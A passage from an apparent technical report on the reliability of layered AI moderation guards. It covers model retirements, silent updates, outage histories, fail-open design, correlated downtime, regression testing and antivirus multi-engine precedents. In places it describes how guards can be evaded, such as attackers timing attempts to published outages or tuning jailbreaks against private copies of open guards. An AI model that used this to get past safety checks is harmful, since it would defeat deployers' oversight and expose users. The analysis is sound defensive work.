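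A provider can retire a model alias even if it is labeled "stable". According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the "stable" and "latest" aliases of its older text-moderation models on October 27, 2025, six months after giving notice. More than five weeks later, toddviola (2025), a user of the website software Drupal, posted a patch to move Drupal's OpenAI module to the newer model. In the meantime, any site still using the old name was sending its texts to a model that had been shut down.

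OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. This notice period applies to retirements, not to upgrades to the model behind an alias. Its list of upcoming shutdowns from November 2026 includes no moderation model.

Customers of Azure AI Content Safety choose an API version, which sets the format of requests and answers. According to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, the company normally retires a version 90 days after the next general release. Customers need to check the dates in retirement notices. In October 2024, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* gave January 28, 2024, presumably a mistake for 2025, as the date when most older versions would lose support.

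A hosted model can change even when the API version stays the same. Lee (2026), in *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, reported on behalf of LG Electronics that Azure's content filter had started to pass inputs it used to block, although the company hadn't changed its settings. One was a Korean request for the latest IT news, which the filter had rated as high-severity violence and now rated as low-severity. The new rating is more sensible, but Lee couldn't tell whether the filter had improved or just become less strict. Microsoft's support staff recommended filter settings and closed the case, without confirming or ruling out a change of model in their published reply.

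Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers an older Classic tier and a newer Standard tier of Bedrock Guardrails. Its *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* presents the tiers as a way for customers to decide when to adopt new capabilities. The Standard tier can still change for existing customers. On November 19, 2025, AWS upgraded that tier's filters for text that contains code "without requiring changes to existing configurations" (*Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*). AWS announced the upgrade, but a customer who missed the announcement could have seen different verdicts with no obvious cause. AWS's *Tailor responsible AI with new safeguard tiers in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) also mentions guardrail profiles, which customers can select to control model versions and upgrades.

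Amazon has also reduced the number of separate guards it offers to new customers. Since April 30, 2026, new customers can't use the prompt safety classifier in its Comprehend service, and AWS's *Amazon Comprehend feature availability change* recommends Bedrock Guardrails instead. On the same day, Amazon closed batch image moderation in another service, Rekognition, to new customers (AWS, 2026). Existing users can still use both.

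An open guard can also disappear from a host's catalogue. Microsoft says its general policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a generally available model, and that requests to a retired model return a 404 ("not found") error. If Microsoft retired its hosted copy of Llama Guard 3, a deployer could run the same weights elsewhere, an option Perspective's customers don't have.

### Outages at OpenAI

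OpenAI's moderation service had at least six periods of errors in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI reported the 2025 incidents on its status page, in *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025), *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025) and a June 2025 notice about errors in omni-moderation-latest. The monitoring site Pingoru keeps copies of the 2026 notices, including *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026) and *API Error Rates* (2026).

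| Date | Services with errors | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| April 9, 2025 | Moderation, image generation | 50 minutes |
| June 6, 2025 | Moderation | 90 minutes |
| November 1–2, 2025 | Moderation | 36 hours |
| March 5, 2026 | Moderation, chat models and others | 25 minutes |
| April 23, 2026 | Moderation | 75 minutes |
| September 17, 2026 | Moderation, chat models and others | 90 minutes |

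A service with 99.9% uptime is down for 8.8 hours a year. The November 2025 incident alone lasted about four times that long, but OpenAI classed it as a partial outage, and the notice doesn't give the share of requests that failed. The list covers only one vendor, so it isn't evidence that others are more reliable.

In March and September 2026, OpenAI's chat models had errors at the same time as its moderation service, according to copies of the incident notices at Pingoru. These incidents were less dangerous for a deployer that used OpenAI for both, because a chat model that is down produces nothing to check. A deployer that paired OpenAI's moderation with another company's chat model would have kept producing answers without the guard. In the other four incidents, the notices list no problem with the chat models, so using OpenAI for both would not have helped.

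### Failing open and failing closed

A product that fails open during a guard outage keeps running but leaves text unchecked. If it fails closed, an outage like the one in November 2025 could block harmless messages for a day and a half.

Some platforms fail open by default. Microsoft's *Content filtering* documentation from 2024 says that if Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering. The response has the status code 200, which normally means success, and only an error message in one field shows that the filter didn't run. Software that checks only for blocked content would treat the response as clean.

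OpenAI lets customers request an answer and its moderation scores in one call. The chat model writes its answer even if the moderation step fails, so the customer's software has to check for an error before showing the answer. OpenAI's sample code does this and stops if either the input or the output check is missing. With streaming, the user sees the answer as the model writes it, but the scores arrive only after the full answer is written, so the output check can't keep the text from the user even when it works.

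Rare outages hardly affect the average miss rate. If a guard misses 20% of harmful messages and fails open 0.1% of the time, the overall rate rises only to 20.08%. But an attacker can watch the vendor's public status page and wait for an outage, when every message gets past that guard.

Retirement is worse than an outage because it is permanent. If a deployer uses Perspective as its second guard and the deployer's software fails open, only one guard will be working from January 1, 2027, and users won't notice. An alarm for repeated errors would detect the problem within minutes.

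### Two services and one cloud region

Suppose two guard services are each up 99.9% of the time and fail independently. Both are up 99.8% of the time (0.999²), and at least one is up 99.9999% of the time (1 − 0.001²).

The first figure applies to a stack that blocks messages unless both guards answer, which would be unavailable for 17.5 hours a year. The second applies to a stack that accepts the verdict of whichever guard is working, which would have no guard for 32 seconds a year. It would run on one guard for the rest of those 17.5 hours. If each guard independently misses 20% of harmful messages, its miss rate would rise from 4% to 20% during that time.

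These figures change if both services run in the same cloud region, a group of data centres that can fail together. The table shows how many hours per year guards are down, assuming each service is still up 99.9% of the time.

| Source of the downtime | At least one guard down | Both guards down |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults only | 17.5 hours | 32 seconds |
| Half from a shared region | 13.1 hours | 4.4 hours |
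| All from a shared region | 8.8 hours | 8.8 hours |

If half of each service's downtime comes from the shared region, the time without any guard grows about 500-fold. The formula for the joint miss rate gives the same result when downtime replaces misses and the correlation (φ) is 0.5. For two guards that each miss 20% of harmful messages, the same correlation only triples the joint miss rate, from 4% to 12%. Correlation matters far more for outages because they are much rarer than misses.

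If a deployer blocks all requests whenever either guard is down, hosting both guards in the same region reduces total downtime, because their outages overlap. A deployer that wants one guard to serve as a backup for the other should host them in separate regions.

Bedrock's Standard tier uses cross-Region inference, which can send requests to other regions in Amazon's cloud. A customer who stays on the Classic tier to keep familiar behaviour can't use this feature. On Azure, only the East US region offers all nine Content Safety features that Microsoft lists, while Germany West Central offers four. A deployer that plans to switch regions in an emergency has to check that the backup region has the features it needs.

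### Open guards on the deployer's own machines

A deployer that downloads an open guard can keep the same weights for years. No vendor can change or withdraw the deployer's copy, and an outage at the vendor won't affect it. But the deployer has to keep the guard running, and if it runs on a rented machine, an outage in a cloud region can still take it down along with a commercial service hosted there.

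A guard with fixed weights will also slowly miss more harmful content as users and attackers adopt new expressions, even though its results on an old test set stay the same. Hartmann and colleagues consider Jigsaw's retraining justified because slurs and coded language keep changing, and they object only to the lack of version numbers and change logs.

Fixed weights also don't guarantee fixed verdicts. Many open guards take their definition of harm from a policy in the prompt, so they may classify the same text differently if an engineer rewords that policy. Hartmann and colleagues warn that developers record prompt versions no more carefully than vendors record model versions. A deployer should save the policy, the threshold and the software version together with the weights.

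A deployer who combines a hosted service with a self-hosted guard has two update schedules and, if the guard runs on separate infrastructure, two hosts. The hosted service may be updated to recognize new slang sooner, and the self-hosted guard, if kept fixed, provides a baseline for comparison. If the two suddenly start to disagree more often while the guard's settings remain the same, either the traffic or the hosted service has changed.

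### Regression tests

A daily regression test, which sends a service the same texts every day, can show whether two services change together and can also distinguish between these two explanations. Because the texts stay the same, any change in the scores beyond their usual variation must come from the service. For public benchmarks, Pozzobon and colleagues similarly recommend that organisers rescore a control set before adding a new model, and rescore every earlier model if the control set's results have changed.

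OpenAI advises customers who migrate to a new model to run representative requests on both the old and new models and compare the outputs. After a silent update, the old model is no longer available, so the deployer needs scores it saved beforehand.

The set must be large enough to include texts that an update affects. Suppose an update makes a service miss an extra 2% of harmful texts. A random sample of 50 harmful texts has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 98% for a sample of 200. If the update affects only Korean texts, an English set of any size won't detect it, so the deployer needs enough texts for each language and type of harm it cares about.

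The total number of flagged texts can stay the same even when individual verdicts change, for example if 30 texts go from flagged to passed and 30 others go from passed to flagged. The deployer should therefore compare the old and new verdicts and scores for each text. If a harmful text's score falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the guard still flags it at a threshold of 0.5, but a slightly reworded version might now pass.

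The texts also need correct labels that don't depend on the service's old verdicts. A test that used those verdicts as labels would have counted Perspective's new score for the football club as a failure. With independent labels, the deployer can see whether an update removed false alarms or added misses, and adjust the threshold if necessary.

When a deployer uses a stack of guards, the test should also record which harmful texts get past all of them, because an update can improve one guard but make the stack worse. Suppose guards A and B each miss 20 of 100 harmful texts, and four texts get past both. B's vendor then retrains it, perhaps on data that A's vendor also used, and B now misses only ten texts, nine of which A also misses. B's miss rate has halved, but the pair's has risen from 4% to 9%. A deployer that tested only B would wrongly conclude that the update had made its stack safer.

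## What multi-engine antivirus scanning showed

Antivirus software is the closest tested precedent for a stack of guards from different vendors. In multi-engine scanning, a service sends one file to many vendors' engines (the part of an antivirus product that checks files for threats) and collects the results. VirusTotal, the best-known of these services, connects to more than 70 vendors. Like a guard, an engine can miss a threat or raise a false alarm. Because every engine checks the same file, researchers can count the threats that get past two or more engines. Most guard benchmarks don't report how often guards miss the same threat.

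Many engines rely on signatures, patterns that identify known malware. A vendor usually needs a sample before it can write a signature, so engines often miss new malware for days or weeks.

### Ten engines on the same malware

In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) described a system that sends each new program on a computer to a central server, where ten antivirus engines scan it. They called the idea N-version protection, after N-version programming. To measure the benefit, they ran the engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over a year, using signatures from the day after collection ended. The table gives the average share of samples that groups of each size missed, counting a sample as caught if at least one engine in the group detected it.

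| Engines | Missed, last three months | Missed, last month | Missed, last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1% | 36.9% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 12.3% | 19.0% | 22.4% |
| 3 | 8.0% | 12.2% | 15.2% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 7.6% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

Adding a second engine cut the miss rate on the newest samples by 18 percentage points, while adding the last five cut it by only four in total.

The engines did not miss samples independently. On average, both engines in a pair missed 22.4% of the newest samples, compared with the 16.1% expected from their separate detection rates if misses were independent. This corresponds to an error correlation (φ) of about 0.29, well within the range of 0.03 to 0.51 for Karne's six pairs of guards. All ten engines missed 5.6%, about a thousand times the 0.006% expected from independent misses. These figures are rough because the last week probably contains only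 about 140 samples. But Eckhardt and Lee's model also predicts that the ratio of actual to expected misses grows as engines are added, because the samples that the first few engines miss are mostly the hard ones.

The choice of engines mattered as much as the number. The best group of three caught 93.6% of the newest samples and the worst caught 69.1%, less than Kaspersky's engine caught alone. ClamAV, a free engine, caught 47% of the newest samples but only about a tenth of those that Kaspersky's engine missed. Still, the four engines that Oberheide and colleagues could use without a paid licence together caught 88%, more than any single engine.

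### Pairs that missed nothing

*An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines* (Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues, 2009) counted joint misses with many more engines. The researchers, at City University London, collected 1,599 malware samples from honeypots (decoy systems that attract attacks) and sent each sample to 32 engines on VirusTotal every day for at least 30 days. No engine detected every sample every day, but 91 of the 496 possible pairs did, and 163 pairs did better than the best single engine. Combining weak engines helped much less. Of the 15 pairs made from the six weakest engines, 14 still missed the malware in more than 10% of the daily checks.

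*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) removed those six engines and used the same data to study larger groups. *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the work with newer malware, again leaving out the weakest engines.

| | 2008 samples | 2012 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Malware samples | 1,599 | 922 |
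| Engines compared | 26 | 35 |
| Pairs that missed nothing | 25% | Under 12% |
| Groups of three that missed nothing | 52% | Under 24% |
| Most engines to miss the same sample on the same day | 14 | 31 |

One hard sample may explain much of the difference between the two studies. If 31 of 35 engines miss a sample, every pair drawn from those 31 misses it too. At most 130 of the 595 possible pairs (22%) could then detect every sample, however well the engines did on the rest.

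Counting perfect pairs makes sense for antivirus engines because many miss very little. The best engine in the 2008 data missed 0.027% of its daily checks. If two guards each missed 20% of 1,599 harmful prompts, they would both miss about 64 of the same prompts even if their misses were independent, so almost no pair of guards would be perfect.

The studies may also overstate how well the engines work in ordinary use. Many of the 2008 samples were variants of each other, and 1,054 of them fell into 81 families, so one good signature could catch many samples. None of the files were harmless, so an engine that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. The testing may have improved the results too, because VirusTotal shares poorly detected samples with vendors.

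Detection sometimes got worse during the tests. One engine lost a detection on 586 of the 1,599 samples, and some engines switched between detecting and missing a sample several times. Gashi and colleagues suggest that vendors may have deleted signatures that caused false alarms. In one example, two engines each missed the same sample on several days, but both missed it on only one day. A second engine can therefore cover temporary failures as well as permanent gaps.

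### One engine under several names

Antivirus vendors can license another company's engine and sell it under their own brand, much as a hosted service could resell an open guard. Zhu, Shi and colleagues looked for such links in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020). They had 65 engines on VirusTotal rescan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. For each engine and file, they split the daily labels into seven-day periods, recorded how often the label changed in each period and the longest run of each label, and compared these histories between engines.

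At a strict similarity cut-off, 16 engines fell into tight groups with at least one other. The 16 include several products with known business ties. Avast bought AVG in 2016, and ZoneAlarm used Kaspersky's engine under licence. Ad-Aware, Emsisoft, eScan and G DATA all licensed Bitdefender's engine, though some added detection methods of their own. A customer who ran Bitdefender, Emsisoft and eScan together would therefore have got verdicts largely from one source.

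But a tight group does not prove that its members share an engine. ESET and Microsoft are also among the 16, and both develop their own engines. Two good engines that label most files correctly from the first day will have similar histories even if they are unrelated. As with guards, shared mistakes that few other engines make would be better evidence of a link.

False alarms can also suggest that products share an engine. In the AV-Comparatives *False Alarm Test September 2020* (2020), Bitdefender, G DATA and Total Defense had six false alarms each, while ESET had two and Kaspersky three. A shared engine could explain the equal counts, but only if the three products flagged the same files. If they did, running all three would produce no more false alarms than running one, but it probably wouldn't catch much more malware either.

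### Copied verdicts

Engines with separate code can still depend on each other if vendors copy verdicts. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file and asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it. The magazine then uploaded the file to VirusTotal, and some months later more than 20 engines flagged it. Kaspersky's *On the way to better testing* describes how the company repeated the test with 20 harmless files, adding false detections for ten of them. Within ten days, up to 14 other companies flagged those ten files.

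Copying probably doesn't explain all of these detections. Kaspersky attributes some to aggressive heuristics, which are general rules for spotting suspicious features. The ten files without a false detection could have served as a control, but Kaspersky's account doesn't give their results. ESET, a Kaspersky competitor that had not flagged the files, noted in *Kaspersky Virus Total and Unacceptable Shortcuts* (2010) that several vendors had detected only one or two of them.

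Another Russian company, Dr.Web, ran a similar test in which it told other vendors that its two samples were clean. According to MalwareTips' *Antivirus Makers Are Really Just a Herd of Sheep, Dr.Web Experiment Shows*, a forum copy of a news story, almost half of the antivirus products on the market flagged the samples a week later.

Kaspersky blamed product tests for encouraging the practice. Testers often used hundreds of thousands of files, too many to check individually, and classified many of them by other engines' verdicts. A vendor could lose points for correctly passing a harmless file that its competitors had flagged. A guard benchmark that takes its labels from another classifier can create the same incentive.

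Copying also lets an attacker spread false alarms. In a 2015 Reuters story carried by the Lincoln Daily News, former Kaspersky employees alleged that the company had secretly planted doctored files to make rivals flag important clean ones. This remains an allegation. Domain-b's *Kaspersky Lab hit with accusations of faking malware to harm rivals* quotes a statement in which the company called its 2010 test a one-time experiment with harmless files and said it had published the results.

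In May 2016, VirusTotal began requiring security companies to add their own scanner to its public service if they wanted to receive other engines' verdicts through its API. New scanners also needed a certification or an independent review. Participants could still see each other's verdicts after the change. The data in which Zhu and colleagues found tight groups comes from this later period, in 2018 and 2019.

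An antivirus company that copies another's correct detection catches a file it would have missed, but copying a mistaken one spreads a false alarm. Copying does harm mainly by making the number of detections misleading, since 15 companies may flag a file because of one company's mistake. Guard makers who train on a teacher model's labels also copy its "safe" verdicts, so they can inherit its misses as well as its false alarms.

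### How many detections should count

If one detection is enough to block a file, false alarms add up, as they do with guards. For example, ESET and Kaspersky's products together would have had three to five false alarms in the 2020 test, depending on how many they shared. Oberheide and colleagues tested stricter rules on 12 harmless files, including printer drivers and password-recovery tools, that at least one of their engines had flagged.

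| Detections required | Malware missed | Harmless files blocked, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 12 |
| 2 | 3.7% | 5 |
| 3 | 4.8% | 2 |
| 4 | 6.1% | 0 |

The team chose these 12 files because they were false alarms, so the table doesn't give a false-alarm rate for normal use. It does show that requiring several engines to flag a file can let through little additional malware when there are ten engines and most malware sets off at least four of them.

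A similar rule reduces detection much more with three engines. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012) found that 52% of groups of three missed nothing if one detection was enough, compared with 4.6% if two had to agree. Even so, majority votes of three engines missed less on average than single engines. Results for small groups are more relevant here because few deployers will run ten guards.

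Researchers who use VirusTotal to label files have never agreed on how many engines must flag a file before it counts as malicious. Zhu and colleagues found 93 papers that explained their method, and 50 of them used a threshold of one. At that threshold, 42% of the files in the year-long study had different labels on different days. Requiring two detections reduced this to 3%, and any threshold from two to 31 kept it below 10%.

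About two-thirds of the 2.6 million label changes were part of a switch that reversed the next day. About 15% of all changes happened with no change in the engine's version or update date. Some disagreements between two engines, or two guards, are therefore noise.

A stable label can still be wrong, so the team also tested the engines on 120 disguised copies of ransomware and 236 harmless programs. Thresholds from two to 15 worked well for ordinary harmless programs, but much less well for harmless programs that the team had obfuscated, meaning scrambled to hide how they work. Legitimate companies also obfuscate their software to protect it. With these programs, Zhu and colleagues found it hard to reach a precision above 90% without missing half of the malware. Voting removes errors that only a few engines make, but not errors that the engines share, such as treating obfuscation as a sign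 of malware. A deployer would have the same problem with guards that all react to alarming words.

Each additional product can also fail for reasons unrelated to how difficult a file is to classify, such as a faulty update. In April 2010, a McAfee update wrongly flagged a core Windows file as a virus and left many Windows XP computers restarting repeatedly. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If five vendors each had an independent 1% chance per year of releasing such an update, a customer running all five products on every computer would have about a 5% chance of being affected each year.

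CloudAV reduces this risk by running each engine in its own virtual machine on the server, so a crash loses only that engine's verdict and doesn't affect users' computers. The server can also decide without an engine that fails to respond. Deployers can isolate guards in the same way. But isolation doesn't help if an update makes a guard flag everything, because a stack that blocks whatever any guard flags would then block all traffic.

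### Where the comparison with guards breaks down

The diminishing returns probably carry over to guards, because the effect depends only on some inputs being harder than others. The size of the gains is less likely to carry over. Many antivirus misses happen because a vendor hasn't yet received a sample that another vendor may already have. In the CloudAV study, McAfee's updates eventually detected 5,147 of the 7,220 samples, on average 48 days after the samples first appeared. Bishop and colleagues point out that a stack is exposed only until the fastest vendor has written a signature.

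Guard makers seem to have no equivalent of VirusTotal for sharing missed prompts, and a guard with fixed weights will keep missing the same ones. A prompt that several guards miss may therefore go undetected much longer than malware that several antivirus engines miss. But a guard can recognise a threat in wording it has never seen, while an antivirus signature may fail after a small change to a file. A second guard therefore benefits less than a second antivirus engine from having seen different examples, and its value depends more on whether it interprets difficult text differently.

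Files also tend to have a clearer correct label than text does. An analyst can run a program on an isolated computer and watch whether it encrypts the disk, as Zhu and colleagues did for their ransomware. Whether a text is harmful is more often a matter of judgement, though antivirus has borderline cases too. Several CloudAV engines flagged PsExec, a tool that both administrators and attackers use to control computers remotely. The team cleared it after checking who had run it and what commands followed, a kind of check that a guard can't make if it sees only a single message.

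Extra engines add less work than extra guards because computers run the same programs repeatedly. On one group of university computers, CloudAV recorded more than 615,000 program launches in a month but only about 1,300 different programs. The server has to judge each program only once, and an administrator can permanently approve a harmless one that an engine flags. Chat messages seldom repeat word for word, so every guard has to check nearly every message, and approving one wrongly blocked message does little to prevent other wrong blocks.

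Attackers can prepare for either kind of stack. In 2018, a US jury convicted an operator of Scan4You, a paid service that let customers check malware against dozens of engines without the vendors receiving a copy. Customers could keep changing a file until no engine flagged it, much as an attacker can practise on private copies of open guards. High detection rates on malware already in circulation are therefore weak evidence that the engines will catch files that someone has tested against them. Similarly, a guard's high detection rate on public jailbreaks is weak evidence that it will catch jailbreaks tested against it.

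Antivirus vendors get a second chance to detect malware, because malware that spreads widely eventually reaches one of them, but a jailbreak that one person uses privately may never reach a guard maker. CloudAV's retrospective detection could partly make up for this. The system keeps every file it has scanned and rescans them all when an engine receives new signatures, which reveals which computers ran malware that the engines had missed. A deployer could likewise run an updated guard on stored conversations to find harmful answers that got through. Users would already have seen those answers, but the deployer could investigate the accounts involved and use the misses to test the stack. This requires keeping users' conversations. Oberheide and colleagues warned that some users might not accept sending their files to a central server, and private chats can be at least as sensitive.
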